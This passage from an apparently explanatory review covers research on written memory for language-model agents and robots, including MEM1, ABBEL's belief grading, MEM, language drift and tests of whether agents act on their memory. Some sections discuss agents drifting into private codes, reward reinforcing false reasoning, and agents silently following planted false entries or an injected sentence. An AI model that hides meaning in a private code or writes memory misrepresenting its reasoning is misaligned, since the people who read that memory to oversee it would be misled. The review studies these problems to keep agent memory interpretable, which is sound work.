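Belief Memory's rule for contrary evidence is also crude. In the tiger problem, two sounds from the left followed by one from the right should leave the agent 85% confident that the tiger is on the left. Belief Memory would reduce that confidence to 25%, no matter how much evidence the agent had already collected.

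Even so, Belief Memory succeeded in 59.9% of ALFWorld tasks when it used half of the available experience, compared with 54.0% for the best competing memory and 22.4% for an agent without one. It also corrected almost twice as many deliberately planted false entries as a version that stored only one conclusion.

It is harder to tell how much of this success comes from storing several possibilities. When the researchers made the system store single conclusions instead, its success rate in ALFWorld fell to 28.7%. But the best competitor also stores single conclusions, and it reached 54.0%. The altered system was therefore unusually weak, so the fall probably overstates the benefit of storing several possibilities.

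Belief Memory also depends on the language model to list the right explanation. In the code game, an agent that assumes digits can't repeat would never list 2-2-1, so it couldn't give that code a confidence score. A record of the original guess and feedback would still let the agent, or a person, find the missing code.

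## How can an agent be trained to write a better memory?

Researchers have trained agents to write better memories by rewarding success at the task, grading the memory itself, or having the agent imitate another model's summaries. Rewarding success works, but it gives the agent little guidance about what to record. Grading helped most when the researchers could calculate what a correct memory should contain. Imitation gives the agent readable sentences to copy, but those sentences can be false. The published examples are still in ordinary English, though the researchers judged this by reading samples and didn't measure it.

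### Rewarding success alone

In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion weights to answer several questions in one task by searching Wikipedia. At each turn, the model writes an "internal state", which contains its notes and its reasoning about what to do next, and then sends a search query. When the results arrive, it writes a new internal state. The program then deletes the old state, the query and the results, so the model loses any information in them that it didn't copy into the new state.

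Each training task combined two questions and allowed six turns. The reward depended on how many answers exactly matched the correct ones, and no part of it scored the memory itself. The model had to learn to keep facts because it couldn't answer without them.

The deletions complicate training because training algorithms normally treat an episode as one continuous text, in which each token can depend on everything before it. MEM1 deletes most of the earlier text as it goes. Zhou and colleagues therefore join the turns into one text for training, but for each token they hide whatever the model had deleted before writing it. Otherwise the algorithm would calculate each token's probability as if the model could still see the deleted text.

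On new tasks with two questions, MEM1 got 0.71 answers right on average, compared with 0.26 for an untrained model of the same size that deleted its history in the same way. With sixteen questions, MEM1 averaged 1.97, or only about 12%, and the untrained model averaged 0.40. MEM1 also beat an untrained model twice its size that kept its whole history, which averaged 0.57 with sixteen questions. That result is less impressive because the larger model seems to have broken down when the number of questions doubled, having averaged 1.55 with eight.

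In examples from Zhou and colleagues, MEM1 keeps separate notes for each question and switches to another question when it gets stuck. Nobody told the model to do this, so rewarding success can teach useful habits.

### Why does success teach so little about what to record?

Lidayan and colleagues suspect that a single reward at the end is a weak signal for learning what belongs in each summary. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train ABBEL, the agent that updates its belief state in one call and acts in another. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results.

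Suppose the model plays a code-breaking game twice, with up to 12 guesses each time. The reward for finding the code after *n* guesses is (13 − *n*) ÷ 12. If it needs five guesses in one game and eight in the other, the rewards are 0.67 and 0.42. Training then makes every token from the five-guess game more likely and every token from the eight-guess game less likely, regardless of whether the sentences in the belief states are true.

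Over many games, training should favor accurate notes, but this can take a long time if a mistake rarely matters. In the earlier example of a three-digit code, the false assumption that digits can't repeat made no difference in seven games out of eight. In those games, other factors, such as a lucky first guess, determine which attempt gets the higher reward, so training strengthens the false assumption about as often as it weakens it.

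MEM1 uses PPO, which trains a second network to estimate future reward at each token, so different tokens can get different credit. But the second network is also trained on the final scores, so its estimates are not independent evidence of whether a note is accurate.

Lidayan and colleagues retrained MEM1, and one of the model's internal states shows the problem. Part of its task was to say which of two films had the older director. The model wrote down each film's release year and concluded from the years that one director was older. A release year doesn't reveal a director's age, but if the answer happened to be correct, the model would receive the same reward as if it had looked up both birth dates.

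Because MEM1 keeps its reasoning in memory, a reader can see this faulty reasoning in the internal state, which can help explain the mistake. An ABBEL belief state might contain only the conclusion, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it. But MEM1's states are slower to read because they are much longer and mix findings with inferences and plans for the next search.

### How does belief grading work?

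Lidayan and colleagues tried to give the model more direct feedback. Their method, belief grading, adds a second comparison to the ordinary training:

1. The model plays the game as usual and receives a reward for the result.
2. The program goes back to each belief update and gives the model the same old belief, action and observation again. The model writes an alternative belief.
3. A grader gives each of the two beliefs a score.
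4. Training makes the belief with the higher score more likely and the other one less likely. It adds this adjustment to the one from the game's result.

Both beliefs start from the same information, so any difference between their scores comes from how the model wrote that one update. A lucky guess later in the game can't affect the scores. If the scores are equal, the comparison has no effect.

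Mistakes carry over into later beliefs, so the program stops grading a game once a belief scores too low. Otherwise, training would penalise sensible updates based on false information.

The method works only as well as its grader, and Lidayan and colleagues tested two very different ones.

### Checking the memory against the correct answer

The first grader was for Combination Lock, which works like the earlier three-digit code game except that all three characters must be different. A simple program can use the full history to list the characters still possible in each position. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, converts the agent's written belief into the same kind of list. The belief scores 1 if the lists match exactly and 0 otherwise.

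In one early game, the agent guessed 0-1-2 and learned that 0 was misplaced and that 1 and 2 were absent. The correct lists are:

- first position: 3 to 9
- second position: 0 or 3 to 9
- third position: 0 or 3 to 9

The agent wrote that the first position could be 1 or 2, the two digits it had just ruled out, so its belief would score 0.

A belief can score 1 and still be incomplete. The lists don't record that 0 must appear somewhere in the code, so a belief that gave the lists but omitted this fact would still score 1. Of the 294 codes that fit the lists, only 84 contain a 0, so the omission would leave the agent with 3.5 times as many codes to consider.

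Even so, the grader helped a lot. The agents trained on codes made from 10 digits and were tested on codes made from 16 letters, with up to 16 guesses. The table shows the average number of wrong guesses, which the paper calls regret, and the longest text the model handled at any step. Each trained result is an average over three runs.

| Agent | Wrong guesses, 7B model | Peak tokens, 7B model | Wrong guesses, 14B model | Peak tokens, 14B model |
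|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, trained | 9.7 | 2,050 | 8.3 | 1,360 |
| ABBEL, untrained | 14.1 | 940 | 11.0 | 700 |
| ABBEL, rewarded for success only | 10.8 | 1,050 | 9.8 | 910 |
| ABBEL, with belief grading | 9.0 | 800 | 8.3 | 740 |

With the 7B model, grading reduced wrong guesses from 10.8 to 9.0, a change well beyond the variation between runs. The graded agent also made fewer wrong guesses than the full-context agent (9.0 against 9.7), but this difference is less certain because the standard errors are 0.4 and 0.2. With the 14B model, the two agents performed equally well.

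The comparison with the full-context agent also isn't quite equal. Grading gave ABBEL extra training in how to interpret feedback, and the full-context agent received no such training. The researchers had another agent that wrote beliefs while keeping the full history, but they didn't grade its beliefs. Grading might have improved that agent too. The result shows that a short written memory can be good enough for this game, but not that the agent benefits from losing its history.

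Grading also made the memory shorter. With the 7B model, ABBEL's peak memory use grew from 940 to 1,050 tokens during training without grading, but fell to 800 with it. The extra beliefs take time to generate, but the graded agent needed fewer guesses per game, so its training took 28 hours on four A100 processors instead of 30.

### Grading without a correct answer

For most tasks, nobody can write a program that calculates the correct memory. Lidayan and colleagues therefore designed a second grader that tests how well the model could reconstruct its latest observation from the new belief. The score is

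$$f(b_{t+1}) = \log \pi(o_t \mid p_I, b_t, a_t, b_{t+1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the latest observation, $b_t$ is the old belief, $a_t$ is the action and $b_{t+1}$ is the new belief. The model π, which is the agent itself, estimates how likely the exact words of the observation are, given the task instructions $p_I$ and everything else in the brackets. If the new belief contains what the agent has just learned, those words become easier to predict.

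Bayes' rule gives another way to understand the score. Leaving out a term that is the same for every candidate belief, it equals

$$\log \pi(b_{t+1} \mid p_I, b_t, a_t, o_t) - \log \pi(b_{t+1} \mid p_I, b_t, a_t)$$

The first term is high when the belief follows naturally from the observation. The second term lowers the score if the model would probably have written the same belief without the observation.

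Suppose an agent is writing a program that scores product reviews, and the user tells it to ignore reviews of fewer than five words. The table compares three possible additions to the agent's belief.

| Addition to the belief | Probability after seeing the user's message | Probability without the message | Difference of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore reviews of fewer than five words." | 0.2 | 0.001 | 5.3 |
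| "The program scores reviews." | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| "The reviews are in French." | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | −2.3 |

The true but uninformative sentence gains nothing, and the invented one does worse.

This grader doesn't penalize the agent for dropping an older fact, because it is also given the old belief and tests only the latest observation. ABBEL made this kind of omission in Wordle when it forgot where the letter R couldn't go. Only the reward for success would discourage such omissions. The researchers mention that a grader could also score the reconstruction of earlier steps, but they didn't do this in their experiments.

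They tested the grader on ColBench, in which the agent writes a Python function of up to 50 lines for a user who gives only a vague description at first. The agent can ask up to ten questions, and another language model plays the user. Ten hidden tests then check the code. The results are averages over five runs.

| Agent | Share of tests passed | Tasks with all tests passed | Peak tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
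| Full context | 0.519 | 0.393 | 1,408 |
| ABBEL, rewarded for success only | 0.455 | 0.314 | 420 |
| ABBEL, with belief grading | 0.479 | 0.356 | 601 |

The gain is much smaller than in Combination Lock. The share of tests passed rose by 0.024, only slightly more than the uncertainty in that difference. The evidence is better for the share of tasks with all tests passed, which rose by 0.042. The graded agent also needed half as many training steps.

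The paper's introduction states that grading reduced the gap with the full-context agent from 21% to 8%. These figures match neither measure in the final results, where the gap fell from 12% to 8% for tests passed and from 20% to 9% for fully solved tasks.

Grading made these belief states longer, and the extra detail can help a reader. In one graded belief, the phrase "MUST BUY!" scored 5 and each "BUY" scored 2. A review containing "MUST BUY!" also contains "BUY", so it is unclear whether it should score 5 or 7. Someone reading the belief could spot this ambiguity before the agent wrote any code.

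### Making the agent write less

A long memory is slow to read for people and expensive for the agent. Success alone doesn't encourage brevity, so Lidayan and colleagues added a penalty for the longest belief in each episode:

$$\mathrm{PBP} = -k\,\max\big(0,\ \max_t |b_t| - T_{\min}\big)$$

Here $|b_t|$ is the length of a belief in tokens, $T_{\min}$ is the length the developer allows without penalty, and *k* sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used *k* = 0.01 and $T_{\min}$ = 400. An episode whose longest belief has 520 tokens therefore gets a penalty of 0.01 × 120 = 1.2, and one that never exceeds 400 gets none. Their appendix describes a small variation that also uses the average length across the batch. The allowance matters because without it the agent compressed its beliefs so much that its performance suffered.

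The penalty is possible because ABBEL separates its memory from its reasoning. In MEM1, the same penalty would also discourage the model from thinking.

The researchers compared these agents on the kind of task used in MEM1. They trained all of them on tasks with two questions each and tested them on tasks with up to sixteen. The table gives the average number of correct answers.

| Agent | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions | Peak tokens with 16 questions |
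|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 0.80 | 2.69 | 3.63 | 9,613 |
| MEM1, retrained | 0.75 | 1.80 | 2.47 | 1,086 |
| ABBEL, no penalty | 0.73 | 2.34 | 3.44 | 1,039 |
| ABBEL, with length penalty | 0.67 | 2.13 | 3.45 | 729 |

With sixteen questions, ABBEL with the penalty got 40% more answers right than MEM1 and used a third less memory. It did nearly as well as the full-context agent while using about a thirteenth of the tokens. But with two questions, as in training, MEM1 did better (0.75 against 0.67). ABBEL's advantage over MEM1 is therefore on tasks longer than those it trained on. The penalty lowered ABBEL's scores on the shorter tasks, though no drop was visible with sixteen questions.

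Shorter beliefs aren't always easier to check. One agent trained with the penalty had to find out whether the building at 200 West Street was taller than the one at 888 7th Avenue. Its belief state recorded that "The building at 110 West 7th Street" was taller. The sentence is clear, but it names a different building, and a reader who hadn't seen the question would have no reason to suspect a mistake. The paper presents this belief as an example of brevity. We can't tell from a single case whether the penalty caused the error.

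The same belief also left out the questions the agent hadn't answered yet. This doesn't harm the agent, because its instructions contain the questions, but a person reading the belief would also need those instructions to see what was missing.

### Learning from written summaries

A robot that takes fifteen minutes to clean a kitchen can't practise as often as a language model playing a guessing game. In March 2026 the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced a robot memory that learns from examples instead. It combines a written summary of the whole task with a video memory of the last few seconds (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026, *MEM*).

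MEM splits the robot's policy into two parts:

$$\pi_{\text{HL}}(l_{t+1}, m_{t+1} \mid o_t, m_t, g) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_{\text{LL}}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-K:t}, l_{t+1}, g)$$

The high-level policy, $\pi_{\text{HL}}$, receives the task goal *g*, the current observation $o_t$ and the summary so far, $m_t$. It writes an updated summary, $m_{t+1}$, and an instruction for the next subtask, $l_{t+1}$, such as "pick up the plate". The low-level policy, $\pi_{\text{LL}}$, turns that instruction into movements, using the recent observations $o_{t-K:t}$.

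To teach the high-level policy to write summaries, the researchers start with recordings of robots doing tasks. Each recording comes with a list of subtasks, described in words and marked as succeeded or failed. They give this list to an existing language model, which writes a summary of everything that matters for the rest of the task. The high-level policy then learns to produce the same summary from the previous summary and what the robot currently sees.

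The researchers instruct the language model to shorten the summary wherever it can. The robot can remember "three bowls" instead of "a light green bowl, a dark blue bowl and a bright yellow bowl" if that is enough detail. In an example from Physical Intelligence, separate instructions to pick up a green plate and a yellow plate become "I picked up the plates".

This method largely determines what the memory can contain. The language model that writes the examples works from the list of subtasks, not from the video, so its examples can't mention that a glass stood near the edge of the counter unless the list does. It also has to predict what the robot will need later, with no reward to correct bad predictions.

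Imitation didn't work very well for MEM1. Zhou and colleagues trained a version to copy episodes that GPT-4o had produced in MEM1's format. It answered single questions exactly right 30.2% of the time, compared with 28.7% for an untrained model and 40.5% for the version trained with reward. Copying good memories doesn't necessarily teach a model to write ones that suit its own searches and mistakes. This result may not carry over to the robot, whose task is quite different, but Torne and colleagues didn't compare their summaries with ones trained by reward.

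### How well does the robot's memory work?

Torne and colleagues tested the robot on tasks that need up to fifteen minutes of memory. In one, it collected the ingredients and cookware for a recipe, put them in the right places and then closed the cupboards. It learned from 42 recipes, and the researchers tested it on five of them in kitchens it had never seen. In another, it cleaned a kitchen by wiping the counters, washing dishes and putting food away. It earned a point for each item or subtask, usually out of six to eight. The researchers ran each version ten times per recipe or task.

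The researchers then removed one part of the memory at a time. They published the scores as a bar chart without exact values, but they describe the effects:

- **No video memory.** The robot could lose track of how long it had been washing a plate or wiping a surface, and sometimes it never stopped.
- **No written summary.** The robot had trouble keeping track of the recipe and remembering to close doors it had opened.
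- **A full list of past subtasks in place of the summary.** This version did much worse than the one with learned summaries.

The full list performs poorly even though it keeps more information. The researchers attribute this to a difference between training and real use. In the training recordings, people nearly always succeed at the first attempt, so "pick up bowl" usually appears once. A robot that keeps dropping the bowl adds "pick up bowl" to its list repeatedly, and the policy hasn't learned to handle such a list. A summary stays the same until the robot has picked up the bowl.

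Torne (2026) adds in conference slides, *Short and Long-Term Memory as an Essential Ingredient for Long-Horizon Manipulation*, that the plain list is "not physically accurate" because it records what the robot set out to do, whether or not it happened. He considers the learned summaries more accurate, but neither the slides nor the paper reports how often they are right.

Leaving out failed attempts helps the robot but could frustrate a reader. If the robot drops a bowl three times before putting it away, the summary may contain only "I placed a bowl in the cabinet". An engineer who wants to know why the task took so long would need the discarded list of subtasks. The researchers mention that a long-term memory should keep subtasks that failed repeatedly.

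The robot does remember recent failures, but in its video memory. When it fails to pick up a chopstick or pulls a fridge door the wrong way, it can use the recent images to try something else. In the experiments, this memory held up to 18 images covering 54 seconds.

A person can read the summary and the current subtask. They can also watch the stored images, but a video encoder turns these into vectors, and nobody can read what the policy takes from them. Anything that happened more than about a minute ago can affect the robot only through the written summary or through traces it can still see, such as an open door. The low-level policy doesn't receive the summary, so the summary can influence the robot's movements only by changing the subtask. A reader can therefore follow the written record of older events, but not how the robot adjusts its grip after a failed attempt.

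Newer robot systems also use written memories. *HiMe* (2026) describes a robot with a planner, a fast controller and a progress monitor. The system can add, update and delete memories. The paper reports an average success rate of 90%, but the tasks differ from MEM's, so we can't tell from this figure which memory is better.

*Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) is closer to MEM. The robot starts with an empty memory and repeatedly updates its text as it sorts packages. The paper points out that the memory and subtasks form a readable log, which people can match to the robot's failures. If the log is accurate, this would help an engineer find where the record and the robot's behaviour diverged.

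### Does training make the text harder to understand?

Rewarding an agent for completing a task doesn't by itself train it to use words in their ordinary sense when it writes its memory. Suppose an agent in the corridor task writes "key" whenever it sees a ball and "ball" whenever it sees a key, then goes to the object its memory doesn't name. It gets the same reward as an agent that names the object correctly. Researchers often use the term "language drift" for a gradual change like this, in which words lose their usual meaning but still work for the agent.

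A language model starts training with ordinary English, so it has no reason to swap the two words either. But training can change its language in other ways. A length penalty rewards abbreviations, even ones that only the agent understands. With the reconstruction grader, the same agent writes the belief and recovers the observation from it, so in principle it could develop a private code and still score well.

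Lidayan and colleagues concluded by inspection that their trained agents' beliefs remained interpretable. They don't report how many beliefs they read, what counted as interpretable or whether anyone outside the team agreed. The examples in their paper are in plain English, but the training lasted only 100 to 260 steps with a very low learning rate, which limited how much the model's language could change. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents trained for much longer.

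In Combination Lock, training with the first grader seems to have made the text easier to understand. The researchers describe the early beliefs as messy and hard to convert into lists, and the later ones as easier to convert. This is probably because a belief scored a point only if Gemini could work out the right digits from it, so a private code would have failed. Using an outside reader encourages the agent to keep using words that others understand. The reconstruction grader might also be safer if a separate model with fixed weights had to recover the observation.

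Another common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving too far from the way it wrote before training. Zhou and colleagues mention such a penalty as part of MEM1's training. It usually takes the form of a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, π is the model in training, and *x* stands for each text they might write. Suppose the original model, after seeing a ball, writes "ball" with probability 0.99 and "key" with probability 0.01. A trained model that always writes "ball" has a divergence of log(1 ÷ 0.99), or about 0.01. One that always writes "key" has a divergence of log(1 ÷ 0.01), or about 4.6. If both models earn the same reward, the one that correctly writes "ball" scores higher because its penalty is smaller.

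The penalty is less useful against errors the original model already tended to make. If that model often left out an older fact or confused two similar addresses, the trained model can do the same with little penalty. Imitation has a similar limit, because it keeps the robot's summaries close to the example summaries but doesn't ensure that a fluent sentence describes what happened.

Combination Lock would be a good place to measure drift. Researchers could save ABBEL's beliefs at several points in training, have Gemini or human readers work out the possible digits from each one, and check their answers against the history. They could do this both for the agent rewarded only for success and for the one whose beliefs are graded. If readers made more mistakes as the agent improved, that would be strong evidence that the agent's words were losing their ordinary meaning.

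## Does the agent act on what its memory says?

Agents sometimes act on what their memory says. When researchers change the text a language-model agent is given, its behaviour often changes, but whether it does depends on the kind of text and on what else the agent can consult. In a broad study from 2026, agents relied on detailed records of earlier tasks and often disregarded short lessons drawn from those records.

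A memory can be clear and true without explaining what the agent does, because the agent may have the same information somewhere else, already know what the text contains, or act out of habit. To test for faithfulness, a researcher changes only the memory and checks whether the action changes.

### Changing one word in the corridor

In the corridor test, a researcher changes "ball" to "key" in the agent's note just before the agent chooses at the split. She leaves its position, its current view and any hidden state alone. She repeats this over many episodes because most policies involve some chance, and she varies which side the ball is on. The effect of the edit is

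$$\text{effect} = \Pr(\text{goes to ball} \mid \text{original note}) - \Pr(\text{goes to ball} \mid \text{edited note})$$

The table shows four invented agents, each of which started next to a ball.

| Agent | Goes to the ball with the original note | Goes to the ball with the edited note | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the note as a person would | 98% | 2% | 96 points |
| Writes "key" for a ball and "ball" for a key | 98% | 2% | 96 points |
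| Uses its hidden state instead of the note | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| Always turns left | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The first two agents both depend on the word, so both are faithful in this sense. To find out whether the word means the same to an agent as it does to her, the researcher also has to compare the word with the object the agent goes to, because the edit alone doesn't show this. The second agent, for example, always goes to the object its note doesn't name.

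An effect of zero is harder to interpret. The third and fourth agents both ignore the note, but only the third has remembered the ball. If the researcher also clears the third agent's hidden state and its success falls to 50%, she has found where it kept the information. The information could also be repeated in the notes. If another sentence mentions "a round object", the agent might rely on that one, and editing only the first sentence would make it look as if the agent ignored its notes.

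The agent might also do something else, such as wander back down the corridor. In that case the text clearly affects what the agent does, but the edit may have produced a memory the agent never saw in training. The edit for Semantic HELM should therefore replace "miner" with "narrow" and not with "key", a word the policy may never have learned to use.

### Records and lessons from earlier tasks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, ran tests like this on agents that save experience from one task and use it in the next. These agents store two kinds of text. Raw records list step by step what an agent saw and did in an earlier task it completed. Condensed lessons are general advice a language model drew from successes and failures.

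The researchers tested four agent frameworks:

- **ExpeL** collects records and lessons in advance and doesn't update them during the test.
- **Dynamic Cheatsheet** updates its memory as it works through the tasks.
- **ReasoningBank** also updates its memory, but gives the agent only lessons.
- **G-Memory** is a shared memory for a team of agents.

Their nine environments were four sets of knowledge questions (HotpotQA, FEVER, GPQA-Diamond and part of MMLU-Pro), two sets of maths problems (AIME 2024 and Game of 24), the household tasks in ALFWorld, and two web environments (WebArena and WebShop). They used 13 language models, six closed models and seven versions of Qwen3. The setup section gives the total as 10, but it lists 13, which matches the abstract.

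They changed the memories in five ways.

| Change | What happened to raw records | What happened to lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Only the introductory line remained | Only the introductory line remained |
| Shuffled | The steps appeared in random order | Not tested |
| Irrelevant | Records from unrelated tasks took their place | Statements such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" took their place |
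| Corrupted | Not tested | Random changes broke up the meaning |
| Filler | Not tested | Strings of symbols replaced all the words |

With G-Memory on ALFWorld, changing the raw records usually lowered the success rate a lot, while changing the lessons usually made little difference.

| Model | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Irrelevant records in place of ones prepared in advance | 78.4% | 47.8% |
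| Qwen3-235B | Emptied records that the agents had collected themselves | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Filler in place of lessons | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Shuffled records that the agents had collected themselves | 75.4% | 47.0% |

The fall from 78.4% to 77.6% is a difference of one task out of 134. The shuffled records still contained all their original steps, so GPT-5.2 depended on the order of the steps.

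The agents may have preferred the records only because they were more detailed. Zhao and colleagues could check this with ReasoningBank, whose agents have only lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success in all four groups of WebArena tasks. But when they replaced the lessons with corrupted, irrelevant or filler text, success barely fell and sometimes rose slightly. They suggest that the agent responded to superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text.

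The researchers compared six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights in ExpeL, where each model writes its own lessons. The larger models completed more tasks, but they were still much less sensitive to changes in their lessons than to changes in their records.

### Why would an agent disregard a lesson?

Zhao and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that many lessons are vague or don't fit the task. They collected cases in which a ReasoningBank agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. With Qwen3-32B, they attributed 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the group of tasks, to lessons that distracted the agent from what the user wanted.

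In one case, a user asked how large a refund to expect for a cancelled order. The agent cited a stored lesson against opening an order's details when the total is already visible, and answered $2,126.32. Without any stored lessons, it opened the order and correctly answered $365.42.

This is odd evidence for the claim that agents disregard lessons, because here the agent apparently followed one. Some lessons may help and others do harm, so that the average hardly moves when researchers change them. (Some of these failures may also be chance, since the researchers picked cases in which the run with lessons went worse.)

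The second proposed cause is how the model processes its prompt. The researchers estimated how strongly the model's output would respond to a small change in each token's embedding, then averaged this over each part of the prompt. In the Qwen3 models, the lessons had little influence, the raw records had a moderate amount, and the history of the current task had the most in the later layers. But they measured influence only at the point right before the agent's final action, so they could have missed the effect of a lesson used many steps earlier, such as one about how to start a search.

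The third cause is that the model may not need its memory. The researchers tested ExpeL with Qwen3-32B on two sets of 100 questions that each require several facts. The agent answered 62% and 48% correctly with its memory intact. It got 63–65% and 44–47% with altered lessons, and 63–65% and 43–47% with altered raw records. The agent hardly depended on its lessons or records for these questions, probably because the model already knew many of the facts.

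### What can an unchanged success rate hide?

Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness by changes in behaviour, but they mostly report success rates, which can stay the same when behaviour changes. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, an agent's lessons turn ten failures into successes and ten successes into failures. Deleting the lessons would change 20 outcomes but leave the success rate the same. The agent could also take different actions without the lessons and still reach the same result.

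A better test would compare the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues, who studied how memories decay with rewriting, used a design that allows this. They removed one of the eight workflows stored in a shopping agent's memory and left the rest unchanged. They then sorted the agent's clicks into six types, so they had a record of what the agent did as well as how often it succeeded.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on HotpotQA was 53% with the original memory and between 47% and 56% with altered lessons. The test used only 100 questions, so these differences could easily be due to chance, but it could also miss a real loss of a few points.

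An agent's behavior may also match a lesson without depending on it. One of ExpeL's lessons is to refine the search when the results are unrelated to the question. A capable model would probably do that anyway, so deleting the lesson wouldn't change its behavior. A test would be more informative if the lesson described something the model wouldn't otherwise do.

The corrupted lessons were also easy to recognise. In the example Zhao and colleagues give, conspicuous error labels replace a few words, and most of the advice is still legible. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) suggests that this kind of damage is fairly harmless. Its agent rewrites its text memory overnight, with part of the material deliberately damaged. When at least one copy of an answer was intact and random text had replaced others, the agent answered 79% of 57 questions correctly. When the other copies instead contained plausible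 wrong details, it answered 40% of 67 correctly.

The agent seems to have noticed the random text. In one run with random text, its memory contained 112 notes marking material as corrupted, compared with one in a run with plausible errors. Changing "ball" to "key" is a plausible error, so it is a harder test than most of the changes to lessons in Zhao and colleagues' study.

It is also unclear how far their results apply to a memory of the current task. An agent can often do without a lesson from an earlier task. In the corridor, however, the agent can't guess or look up that "the first object was a ball", so we should expect a trained agent to depend on that memory more. Still, agents can ignore specific facts too. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested agents that use tools. In 55 episodes of the hardest tasks, the text retrieved from memory contained the correct and most recent value,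 but the agent acted on that value in only 30.

### Testing one memory at a time

Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, uses interventions to decide which memories an agent should use. His method, Causal Memory Intervention, has the model answer a question three times: without any memory, with one candidate memory, and with an altered version of that memory. It scores each answer and calculates

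$$\text{utility} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{no}}, \qquad \text{stability} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{altered}}$$

If the three scores are 0.4 without the memory, 0.9 with it and 0.8 with the altered version, the utility is 0.5 and the stability is 0.1. The method keeps a memory if its utility is above zero and its stability is at least zero.

"Stability" is a confusing name for this difference. If the altered memory had scored only 0.1, the stability would have been 0.8, even though a small alteration had removed the benefit. For our purposes, the number is more useful as a measure of how much the answer depends on the memory's exact content.

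Srivastava tested the method with GPT-4.1 on 87 questions about long conversations. On average, useful memories raised the score by 0.307, irrelevant ones lowered it by 0.009 and deliberately misleading ones lowered it by 0.033. Without any memory, the model succeeded on only 3.4% of the questions, so its score had little room to fall. It could have gone from answering "I don't know" to giving a confident wrong date and scored about the same. The small drop from misleading memories therefore doesn't show that the model ignored them.

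An ordinary similarity search retrieved nearly all the misleading memories, while Causal Memory Intervention selected none. Yet their final scores were almost the same, at 0.839 and 0.846. GPT-4.1 evidently disregarded most of the misleading memories when it also had useful ones.

The method chose memories using information that a working agent wouldn't have. It was given labels marking which memories were harmful, and its scores depend on knowing the correct answer. Its three-way comparison is a sensible way to measure a memory's effect, but Srivastava applied it to single answers, not to an agent that acts over many steps.

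### What happens when researchers change text during a task?

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) comes closer to the corridor test. The agent has to archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. Every so often, a background program locks or unlocks a file and reports which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. The agent has to work that out from the history, which stays in its prompt.

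They first tested what happens when a correct note goes out of date. In 75 situations, the agent had noted that a file was unlocked, and a later announcement meant it was now locked. When Qwen3-8B had to act without reasoning first, it moved the locked file in 31 situations with its old notes in the prompt, but in only 10 when the researchers removed them. The notes therefore influenced the agent, in this case by misleading it. When it could reason before acting, it still moved the locked file in 21 situations.

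They then swapped the agent's reasoning between paired histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Across 114 pairs, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given the reasoning it had written for that history, but moved it in 43 pairs when given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly, except that swapping had little effect when the lock had changed since the start.

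The most surprising result came when the researchers made a smaller edit, changing only the statements about whether the file was locked and leaving the rest of the reasoning alone. The agent's decision to move the file changed in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the plan in the text more than the fact the plan was based on.

In the corridor test, if the agent has written "The first object was a ball, so I should go to the ball", changing only the first "ball" may have no effect because the plan to go to the ball remains. The test should be easier to interpret with ABBEL, which instructs the model to leave future actions out of its belief state.

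Mouseli and Moayedi also gave Qwen3-8B an accurate, readable table of every file's status right before it acted. Even with this table, the agent broke the rule in 32 of 101 attempts to move or delete a file, versus 3 of 52 with its own reasoning.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* that one sentence can redirect an agent. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moves through a small grid with a key, a door and a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning and added a sentence asserting that its second-choice action was correct. This sentence always changed the agent's preferred action if the agent had given the action it eventually took a probability below 0.7. When that probability was 0.95 or above, the sentence changed the preferred action in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed it in only 9.6% of cases.

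In three other cases, the agent correctly said there was a wall in a certain direction but walked into it anyway. The researchers had asked about the wall separately, so the answer was not part of the agent's input when it acted. This agent also sees the whole grid at every step, so it doesn't need a memory. The added sentence told it what to do, whereas a memory would usually tell it what had happened.

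Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, corrupted entries in an agent's memory by hand during a task. Their web-research agent, CORAL, keeps a written list of its progress and the facts it has verified. When its context becomes cluttered, it can delete everything except its instructions, the question and this list. The agent silently followed entries corrupted right after it had made its plan. It often caught later corruption, when it had more context to check entries against, but a reset deletes that context.

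These are individual examples, not measured rates, but they suggest a trade-off. An agent that can check its memory against other information depends less on the text, so the text is a less reliable guide to its actions, but the agent is also harder to mislead with a false entry.

### Which routes lead from the past to the next action?

How much we can learn from editing the memory depends on which other routes information can take. The table leaves out traces in the environment, which are possible in all these designs.

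| Agent | Stored text that a researcher can edit | Other routes from the past |
|---|---|---|
| ABBEL | Written belief state | None |
| Semantic HELM | Retrieved words, which a language model turns into a vector | None |
| Physical Intelligence's robot | Written summary | Up to 54 seconds of video |
| CORAL before a reset | List of progress and facts | Everything since the last reset |
| CORAL after a reset | List of progress and facts | None |
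| Mouseli and Moayedi's agent | Notes and earlier reasoning | Full history of observations and commands |

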